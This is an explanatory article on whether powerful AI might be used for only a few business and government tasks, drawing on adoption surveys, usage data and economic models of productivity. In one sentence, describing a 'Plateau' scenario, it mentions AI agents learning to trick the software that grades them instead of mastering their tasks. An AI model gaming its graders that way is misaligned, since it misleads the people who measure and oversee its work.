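# Powerful AI used only for narrow business and government tasks: could economic pressures keep AI from being transformative?

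## What is the scenario, and what would count as transformative?

Powerful AI in narrow use is a possible future in which very capable AI systems exist, but firms and governments regularly use them for only a few kinds of task. Suppose a system could do most of what an office worker does at a screen, such as drafting contracts, reconciling accounts, planning product launches and answering patients' letters. Software companies buy it to write code, insurers to screen claims, and intelligence agencies to sort intercepted messages. Almost nobody else uses it for anything important. Perhaps computing power is too expensive, reorganising would cost a firm more than it expects to gain, or no manager wants to take responsibility for the system's mistakes. Accountants, clinics and town halls carry on much as before, and ten years later the economy has changed far less than the system's abilities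 would suggest.

### From capability to transformation

The scenario makes sense only if capability, deployment and economic transformation are separate things. Capability is what a system can do given the access, time and computing power it needs. Deployment is regular use of the system on real tasks, as distinct from building or testing it. Transformation is what may follow if enough people deploy AI on enough important work and reorganize their other activities around it.

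A task here is a type of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reviewing a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks. AI use is narrow if people use AI for only a small share of the economy's tasks, or if only a small number of customers have it. Even a fully general AI system can be used narrowly.

Capable AI often goes unused. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported in 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users ran its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. Use rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user, which suggests that habit or inconvenience had been a large part of the obstacle. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in the same newsletter that year, describes a limit that no improvement in the model can remove. An AI system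 cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people should not and will not allow this.

For a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, cut the path more finely, into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. His example starts with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Next comes a code editor that someone builds on them, then individuals who use the editor to make simple apps, and at the far end "extreme personalization", presumably a world in which people have software made to measure. A technology can get stuck between any two of these. (Narayanan and Kapoor say "deployment" when a capability reaches users inside a product, and "diffusion" when people actually work with it. Deployment in the sense of regular use is closer to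 their diffusion.)

### Three versions of the scenario

The scenario comes in three versions, which differ in where the narrowness sits.

In one version of the scenario, companies build only specialised systems, such as a claims screener, a code writer and a translator. None can do another's work, so there is no unused general ability. This protects against upheaval less than it appears to. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) treats a large collection of separate services that together perform every task as one route to the most radical kind of change, and a single human-level system as another. For the economy to stay roughly as it is, the specialised systems must also stay few, or stay out of the work that matters most.

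In another version, companies build general systems, but customers use them for only a handful of tasks. The office system in the opening picture is an example. This version needs the most explaining, because the developer has already paid for the unused ability. Once a model exists, the costs of a further use are the computing power to run it (inference compute) and the work of fitting it into the customer's business. For the ability to stay unused, those costs or the risks involved would have to outweigh what that use could earn.

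In the remaining version, only a few firms and agencies have access to strong systems, and everyone else goes without or uses something weaker. The supplier might have too little computing power to serve more customers, a government might reserve the system for itself, or the developer might judge general release too dangerous. Restricted access is easy to confuse with concentrated ownership. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers, includes one called "Big AI", in which a few dominant companies control the technology, but AI also becomes the interface for daily life and raises productivity across whole sectors. A few companies selling to hundreds of millions of buyers would be a monopoly problem, but AI use would still be widespread.

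All three differ from a halt in technical progress. The Centre for Future Generations also has a scenario for such a halt, called "Plateau". High-quality training data runs out, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and investors lose interest in ever larger models. AI settles into useful but limited applications because it cannot do more. In the gentler of two endings, nearly everybody uses it because small models run cheaply on phones and laptops. This is nearly the opposite of narrow use, where AI is very capable but little used.

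These cases would turn out differently if computing suddenly became ten times cheaper. If technical progress had halted, more people would get the same limited tools. If general systems had few uses because they cost too much to run, their use would widen quickly. If the obstacle was liability or the difficulty of reorganising a firm, little would change. If only a few customers had access, the result would depend on whether the supplier had limited access because it was short of chips or for other reasons.

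The Centre for Future Generations considers non-disruptive futures unlikely because even current AI, if widely adopted, can change the nature of work. That may be true, but in the narrow scenario AI is not widely adopted, so the Centre is assuming the point at issue.

### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Open Philanthropy, most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, partly because there is so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The bar is very high, because the industrial revolution began self-sustaining growth that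 has lasted to the present. Many technologies that changed daily life, including the internet, did not start growth of this kind.

Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- systems capable of doing everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- systems capable of performing, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
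- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its core that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The short definition concerns AI's effects, while the descriptions of artificial scientists and workers in the detailed definition concern its capabilities. Karnofsky saw that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. With narrow use, AI could meet only the detailed one. For example, a system might be able to do most of the world's paid work for what human workers cost, yet hardly be used. (If it cost ten times as much as a person, it would fail that part of the detailed definition too.) We therefore have to judge whether economic pressures could keep AI from being transformative by its effects, because a test of capabilities would be settled once the model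 was finished, however little it was used.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought a single category was too coarse and proposed three grades. All three involve "practically irreversible change", meaning a change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity is an example, because nobody could now remove it without a catastrophic loss of life. The grades differ in how many parts of life the change reaches (breadth) and how large the change is (extremity).

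| Grade | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and their effect on warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, typically with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As broad as that, and extreme enough to change the measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

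What Karnofsky calls transformative corresponds to the radical grade here, so the terms are easy to confuse. The middle grade is where general-purpose technologies belong. Economists use that term for a technology that starts with much room for improvement and eventually spreads widely, finds many uses and has effects well beyond the places where people first applied it. Electricity is the standard example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that productivity gains from such technologies often arrive late, after many complementary inventions.

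On this scale, the opening scenario could easily count as narrowly transformative. If the intelligence agencies' few uses of AI permanently changed what a state can know about its citizens, that would be a practically irreversible change in one domain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the surveillance tools that existed when they wrote might be enough to cause such a change.

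AI could be used for only a small share of tasks and still have a large effect. Karnofsky argued that AI might be transformative through a small number of domains. His example was systems that speed up science as a whole by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Research is a small part of the world's work, but if it were one of the few tasks for which people bought powerful AI, narrow use could be transformative. The claim that narrow use would leave the world much as it is therefore also depends on an assumption about which tasks those are.

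### Where the idea comes from

The scenario seems to have no founding text. People have assembled it from the economics of general-purpose technologies, growth theory, studies of how organisations adopt new tools, and written scenarios about AI. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), an essay in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, had already combined many of these ideas. It judges AI by its observed economic effect and takes as its baseline that trend growth in income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. It argues that the tasks AI does not speed up would limit the gains from all the others, and that law and politics might keep AI out of the sectors that most need it. These economic and social arguments do not depend on the essay's technical doubts, which reflect the state of AI in 2023.

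*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* is an early informal statement of this scenario. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match or outperform people at a wide range of tasks. The piece is a short comment in *BrownHairedEevee's Quick takes*, a thread opened in October 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The commenter made four arguments.

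The comment begins with the claim that most companies that use machine learning use simple models, because no competent data scientist picks a sophisticated model where a simpler one would do, and that only a few technology companies have the means or the motive to build large ones. This is now the most outdated part of the comment, because it assumes that a firm that wants a large model must build it. Developers now bear the cost of training and sell access, so a firm with no AI researchers can use a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. AI as Normal Technology reported in 2025 that OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models to jobs like advising farmers on pesticides.

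The argument from diminishing returns is based on scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Loss falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a small positive number. If α were 0.1, each doubling of N would multiply the loss by about 0.93, so a loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.93, then 0.87, then 0.81, with each improvement smaller than the last. This arithmetic is correct, but firms care about money rather than error. The commenter recognized this and pointed out that software markets tend to have superstar economics, in which the best search engine might be a hundred times as profitable as the second best. Going from 97 to 98 percent could then be worth far more than going from 96 to 97. The companies that went on building large models apparently found this counterpoint stronger than the argument against building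 them.

The point about testing has held up better. Engineers check software against a suite of tests for the things it is meant to do, and nobody knows how to write such a suite for a system meant to do anything. Developers released general models anyway, so customers have to find out for themselves whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job.

The last argument is about opportunity cost. On this view, people have a comparative advantage in tasks such as planning, and machines in tasks such as machine vision at scale, so most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them. This was wrong as a prediction about developers, since OpenAI and others openly aim to build general AI. It can still be defended as advice to ordinary firms, although the division of labour looks dated now that general models write code and draft plans.

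So the comment is more convincing today as a case for using general AI sparingly than as a case against building it. It was about a world of specialised systems, but the arguments that still hold apply to a world in which general systems exist and have few uses.

### Slow diffusion and lasting narrowness

The best-known account of why powerful AI might change the economy slowly is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They see a long causal chain between a gain in capability and an effect on society, with many obstacles outside the AI system itself. Someone has to develop products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. They therefore expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, and they don't treat a new model's performance, whether disappointing or brilliant, as evidence for or against their view.

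Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to arrive over decades, but they reject the narrow scenario, saying outright that AI will not become a niche that most people can ignore. They leave open whether growth will ever speed up dramatically. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that seems to allow for machines taking over much of human endeavour within a few decades. *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve their own successors in a self-reinforcing loop.

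Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will diffuse slowly, whereas lasting narrow use would require an equilibrium, a situation in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a technology locked in by its own past. Its layout is commonly thought to be poor, but a typist who alone learns a better one still finds QWERTY on every other desk, and a manufacturer who alone sells a better one finds few typists to buy it. Narrow use of AI would last in the same way if an insurer that also handed its pricing and customer dealings to AI fell behind rivals that used it only for claims. If that insurer came out ahead, the others would have to follow, and narrow use would turn out to have been an early stage of slow diffusion, though for some years the two would look the same from outside.

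## How narrowly is powerful AI used today?

Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and so far it has had little effect on jobs or productivity, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by four Federal Reserve economists who did most of their analysis in June 2026. They found some effect on people at the start of their careers and on a few occupations. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but they thought most of the rise came before generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) had spread. Their evidence supports the claim that AI use is narrow now, but they do not expect it to stay narrow. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, think it likely to bring large and lasting productivity gains, and believe that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

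### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18 percent of firms surveyed from November 2025 to January 2026 had. The share stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put it at 22 percent in July in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising at this rate, about six points a year, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. This is a rough illustration of the speed, not a forecast, because new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

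Few of the firms that don't use AI are about to start. Between December and May, only 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and firms have become good at predicting this. TechInformed reported that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expectations with their later AI use. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, a little over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

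Bigger firms are more likely to use AI. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the Census answers by firm size, and in August 2026 the share using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of survey respondents who reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent.

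Surveys of executives find much higher rates of AI use, but they also suggest that the use is shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70 percent of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the top executives used it regularly, but the average was only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter of the executives did not use it at all. Over 80 percent of the firms reported no impact over the previous three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Those executives thought AI had raised productivity, but the researchers measured smaller gains than the executives perceived.

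### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States over the same few months range from 18 to 78 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares three American surveys. The table adds the reweighted Census figure and the four-country survey.

| Source | Who answered | When | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
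| Allen, from Census data | US firms | December 2025 | Firms using AI | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues, from Census data | US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen, from the Real-Time Population Survey | US individuals | November 2025 | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Allen, from the Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders of US firms | November 2025 | Firms using generative AI, weighted by employment | 54% |
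| Allen, from the Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders of US firms | November 2025 | Firms using any AI, weighted by employment | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms using AI | about 70% |

Part of the difference comes from weighting. In a plain count of firms, a bakery with six employees counts as much as a bank with sixty thousand. TechInformed notes that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but only 26.6 percent of employment. If every larger firm used AI and no small firm did, 5 percent of firms would use it, but they would employ about 73 percent of the workforce.

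TechInformed is right that this helps reconcile 18 percent with 78, but it helps only a little. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, they got 32 percent. Not much more than a third of even the largest firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, so no weighting of those answers could reach 78. The rest of the gap must come from who answers and how the question is worded. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes the long-standing mismatch between surveys of workers and surveys of firms more to survey design than to economics.

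The workers' figure suggests that the Census respondents miss some use. 41 percent of workers use AI, but only 32 percent work at firms that report using it, and not everyone at those firms will be a user. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in firms that had not adopted it, and also firms that had adopted it where workers did not use it for their own tasks. An employee who pastes a letter into a chatbot may never tell whoever fills in the Census form.

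Wording also affects comparisons over time. Poleg points out that the Census Bureau asked about the use of AI in producing goods or services until 17 November 2025, then widened the question to any business function. Allen found that the share of businesses reporting AI use under the old question grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. Joining the two series produces a jump in late 2025 that comes partly from the new question.

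None of these percentages measures how much AI a firm uses. A firm that summarised one contract in a fortnight counts the same as a firm that runs its whole customer service on agents. Bonney and colleagues used more detailed Census questions and found that many of the firms confined AI to three or fewer tasks, that 66 percent used it to assist people with their tasks, and that only 2 percent reported cutting jobs because of it.

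### What people use it for

The Anthropic Economic Index uses software to sort conversations with Claude, the AI developer Anthropic's chatbot, by type of work without showing anyone the text. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations from a week in February. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35 percent of those on the Claude website. The latest edition, from June (Anthropic, 2026), instead counted what each conversation produced, and code and technical work made up only about a sixth of the total.

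The two figures measure different things. A programmer who asks what an error message means is doing a computing task, but she receives an explanation. Both figures leave out much of the coding, because programmers have been moving from the chat window to Claude Code, a separate tool that writes and runs programs. By any count, programming makes up a much larger share of Claude's use than of the economy. Anthropic estimates that computing occupations account for roughly 30 percent of use, compared with 4 percent of American jobs.

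Outside programming, people mostly use Claude to produce text. The June edition found that explanations made up 17 percent of conversations in the chat and office products, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. Personal use accounted for about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends.

Anthropic also separates automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, where the user learns, checks work or develops it together with Claude. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52 percent of conversations were augmentation in November 2025, and Anthropic found that the share had risen slightly by February. Automation was more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, making up 77 percent of their use in the *Anthropic Economic Index report*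 of September 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, so these numbers don't show a clear trend towards full automation.

How much people delegate to AI seems to depend at least as much on the product as on the model. Someone writing a blog post in Anthropic's chat or office products typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, the typical session that produces a blog post contains one human instruction. Claude Code users more often choose the strongest model, but when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model, people still delegated more in Claude Code. So a better product can lead people to delegate more even if the model doesn't improve.

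All of this describes one company's customers, who are unusually technical, and Anthropic relies on its own models to do much of the sorting.

### The "capability overhang"

OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them the "capability overhang". The main evidence in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) is that a typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking capability" as a typical user. OpenAI measured this by counting reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates while it works through a problem before answering. It compared the 95th percentile of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, with the median. Power users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so the rest of the difference comes, roughly, from their sending more than twice as many messages.

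This ratio measures how unequally people use ChatGPT. It would stay at seven if every subscriber doubled their use. It would also stay at seven if OpenAI released a far better model and nobody changed their habits, even though the overhang, as OpenAI defines it, would have grown. OpenAI acknowledges that the ratio is an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the most the tools can do.

Reasoning tokens are also an imperfect measure of value, since a short answer about a drug interaction may be worth more than a long one about a spreadsheet. Anthropic found that work conversations in better-paid occupations generally use more tokens, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

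OpenAI's business customers offer a more direct sign of unused ability. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise every month, 19 percent had never tried data analysis, 14 percent had never used a reasoning model and 12 percent had never used search. Their accounts included these features, so price cannot have been the obstacle. But more than four in five had tried each feature, which is evidence against the idea that people don't know what the tools can do.

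OpenAI sells the remedy it recommends. Its report ends with programmes that bring ChatGPT and related training to governments, schools and health systems, and it lists 11 countries that have signed up. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* equates seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power, which OpenAI sells. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. At a flat monthly price, heavier use costs OpenAI money at first, so the benefit would have to come from upgrades and from contracts with firms and governments. This conflict of interest is a reason to distrust the sevenfold figure as a measure of lost output. But the Federal Reserve economists and the executive surveys, which have no stake in ChatGPT sales, also suggest that much ability goes unused.

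### Many users, few tasks

The evidence does not fit the version of the scenario in which AI use is narrow because only a few customers have access. OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in January 2026. Its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Carollo and colleagues observe that AI model developers already account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output.

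The figures do resemble the version in which customers have general systems and use them for a handful of tasks. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, many of them for an explanation, a draft or some code, and most firms have changed little else. Even that needs a qualification, because the uses are quite varied when taken together. Anthropic saw more than 3,000 different work tasks on its website in November 2025, and by Anthropic's count about 49 percent of jobs had seen Claude perform at least a quarter of their tasks for somebody. But a task enters that count when a few people have tried it, which is a long way from regular use across an occupation. (The firm surveys leave out government agencies, whose use could be deeper or shallower.)

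Anthropic is an example of deep use. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published in October, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by its employees. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. By contrast, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an hour and a half a week. Agent hours are not directly comparable with human hours, because one person can run many agents at once. A company that makes AI also has better access to it and more expertise than an ordinary firm. Anthropic's example therefore shows how much current systems can be used, but not how much of that use an ordinary firm would find worth paying for.

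### An early stage or a lasting one

We would see data like these whether AI use is still in the early stages of spreading or will stay narrow. *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes concentration in a few places and tasks as a hallmark of the early adoption of technologies in general. If that is right, today's concentration is weak evidence about whether AI use will stay narrow.

The trend is not decisive either. On the Claude website, the ten most common tasks fell from 24 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026, which suggests that use is broadening. But among businesses that build Claude into their own software, the share for the ten most common tasks rose from 28 percent to 33 percent between August 2025 and February 2026, which suggests the opposite. The website share fell partly because programmers took their work elsewhere and partly because new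 users asked about sports results and home repairs. Anthropic interprets the website figures as a standard adoption curve, in which early users concentrate on a few valuable tasks and later users bring a wider variety. More users asking about sports results would also be compatible with an economy mostly unaffected by AI.

In July the Federal Reserve (2026) set out indicators for judging whether AI's effects remain concentrated in investment or begin to appear in the labour market and productivity. These would show a transformation once it had begun, but as long as they stay flat, they are consistent with either a slow start or a lasting limit on AI's effects.

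To distinguish slow diffusion from lasting narrow use, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years after they adopt AI and measure the share of their working hours or tasks that AI handles. An average across the whole economy wouldn't be enough, because it rises whenever new firms adopt AI, even if those firms only ever use it to draft emails. If the firms that adopted AI in 2024 used it for 4 percent of their work after one year, 8 percent after two and 15 percent after three, that would be slow diffusion. If the share stayed at 6 percent while models improved and became cheaper, narrow use would look much more likely to last.

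Parts of such a measurement exist. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months did more work with it than newer users, across slightly more tasks. They also succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for differences in task, model, use and country. But the data no longer included people who had given up on Claude. Bonney and colleagues found that firms which build AI into more of their operations tend to perform better. If AI caused the difference, this would be evidence against AI use staying narrow, but successful firms may simply have more money and better managers for trying new tools.

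The most recent evidence is Anthropic's *Working with AI* (23 November 2026), for which the company's economists interviewed people at 58 of its business customers. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, while companies that handed out licences and waited tended to use it only for single tasks, with modest benefits. All 58 were still customers, so the sample excludes firms that had tried Claude and dropped it. Interviewing the same companies again in two years, including any that have cancelled by then, would show whether those with single-task uses had adopted broader ones.

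## How much could narrow use change the economy?

Most firms use AI for only a few tasks. How much this could add to output depends on both how much of the economy's work AI touches and how much it saves on that work. If AI made 5 percent of the economy's work free, the gain might be large, but if it saved only a few minutes here and there on the same 5 percent, hardly anyone would notice. Economists have a simple way to combine the share of work affected with the savings on it.

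### Multiplying tasks by savings

Hulten's theorem, which goes back to a 1978 paper by the economist Charles Hulten, concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When some tasks become cheaper, the gain is roughly:

rise in TFP ≈ share of total spending that goes to the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

If the affected tasks account for 5 percent of spending and AI makes them 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 1 percent. The economy can then produce everything it did before with about 1 percent fewer resources. The AI system's capability affects this gain only through the share of spending on those tasks and how much their cost falls.

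Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to existing estimates of how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. In the working-paper version, he estimated a gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Saving about 13 percent on 5 percent of the economy's spending would give the same result.

This figure is a total for the decade, not an annual rate. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about an earlier draft, stressed that Acemoglu's estimate, then 0.71 percent, amounted to about 0.07 percent a year. The blogger thought 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible. Hulten's rule helps explain this tenfold disagreement. Anyone who believes the higher figure must think that AI will affect many more tasks, save much more on each, or do something the rule leaves out. Acemoglu's inputs also came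 from studies available by 2024, before firms had much experience with AI agents, so his estimate is now more dated than his method.

### Why a few tasks can add only so much

Hulten's rule is an approximation for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what happens if AI becomes extraordinarily good at a few things. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can also handle large changes. In the model, output comes from combining many tasks, and either labour or capital can perform each one.

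The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people use more of a task when it becomes cheaper relative to others. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, when a task's cost halves, the economy uses only about 41 percent more of it relative to other tasks, so total spending on it falls.

Suppose every task costs 1 per unit at the start. AI then lowers the cost to c on tasks that account for a share s of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price of a unit of output becomes:

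P = ((1 − s) + s√c)²

If wages and the cost of capital stay the same, output per unit of input rises to 1/P times its earlier level. If AI halves the cost of 5 percent of tasks, the square root of c is about 0.707 and the sum in the brackets is about 0.985. P is the square of that sum, about 0.971, so output rises by 3 percent. If AI makes the same tasks free, P is 0.95², or about 0.90, and output rises by 11 percent. If AI makes half of all tasks free, P is 0.5², or 0.25, and output quadruples.

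The table gives the rise in output per unit of input for other combinations, calculated from the same formula.

| Share of spending on affected tasks | Cost halved | Cost cut by 90 percent | Tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% | 23% |
| 20% | 13% | 34% | 56% |
| 50% | 37% | 131% | 300% |

Halving the cost of a fifth of all tasks raises output more than making a twentieth of them free. If AI were used only for that twentieth, it could not raise output by more than 11 percent, however much it improved.

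Bottleneck tasks, the ones that AI does not speed up, limit how much narrow use can change the economy. If reviewing a contract cost nothing, a construction company would have more contracts reviewed, but it wouldn't sign a hundred times as many, because workers would still have to pour the concrete. In the model, if the cost of a task falls by 99 percent, the economy uses ten times as much of it relative to other tasks, but the task's share of spending drops from 5 percent to about half a percent. Further improvements to that task then affect only a very small part of the economy.

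This ceiling exists only if the elasticity is below 1. Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 comes from earlier work and traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. If AI cut the cost of 5 percent of tasks to a thousandth, output per unit of input would rise by about 10 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, it would rise by about 41 percent and keep rising without limit as the cost fell further. If people could not substitute between tasks at all, even making those tasks free would add only about 5 percent. The elasticity is probably higher over decades than over a few years, because people have time to find new uses for what has become cheap, so the limit on narrow use is more likely to hold in the near future than permanently.

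These gains also raise the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. An 11 percent gain spread over ten years would add about one percentage point a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterward. People would notice that, but it would not start lasting growth as the industrial revolution did.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the full version of their model to compare three possible economies at the start of 2030. In this version, wages and the cost of capital can change, firms can build more equipment, and office workers who lose their jobs have to look for others. All three scenarios start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the work people do and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work.

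| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI-performed work that is fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
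| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario's result is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial scenario's is close to forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. The extreme scenario would be unlike anything in economic history. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios. They find that almost all of the difference between the scenarios would appear after 2027, so current data cannot rule any of them out.

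The scenarios differ more in how much work is done with AI than in the gain on each task. The share of work done with AI is seven and a half times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, while the gain, measured in logarithms, is less than three times as large. We can use Hulten's rule to combine the share from one scenario with the gain from the other. Using AI for 4 percent of work with the extreme scenario's gain would raise TFP by about 1.9 percent, while using it for 30 percent of work with the modest scenario's gain would raise TFP by about 5.4 percent.

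Narrow use of powerful AI fits into this model easily, because only the product of the first two rows affects output. AI might be able to affect half of all work while people use it for 8 percent of that half. This would again be 4 percent of all work, and with the same gain per task GDP would be 1.6 percent higher, exactly as in the modest scenario. Unlike in the modest scenario, though, AI would have become far more capable. (Labour receives 60 percent of income in the model, so 4 percent of human work is 2.4 percent of all spending. If AI did that work for nothing, output per unit of input would rise by about 5 percent.)

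GDP rises by more than productivity because automation also leads firms to invest. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity is 3.1 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. The GDP gain falls to 6.4 percent if the supply of capital responds much less to higher returns, and reaches 10 percent if investors supply any amount at an unchanged return. So shortages of equipment could reduce the gains even if AI use spread as the scenario assumes.

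Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it. The median respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional at six of eight tasks ranging from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. But the median respondent expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it could do. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

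This result comes from applying the model to people's answers. Respondents weren't asked to forecast GDP, and only 3,259 of them answered every question the calculation needed. The estimate of AI's reach may also be too high. The median office or professional worker's answers about the eight listed tasks implied that AI could do 71 percent of cognitive work. But when such workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours. If we use that figure and keep the 40 percent, people would use AI for about 7 percent of all work instead of 18 percent.

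Korinek and colleagues acknowledge many omissions. They leave out catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises, as well as the value of AI used at home, which mostly lies outside GDP. Their model does not separate computing power from other capital, so it cannot show the effect of a chip shortage. They also assume that AI affects only cognitive work and that robots do not advance rapidly, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

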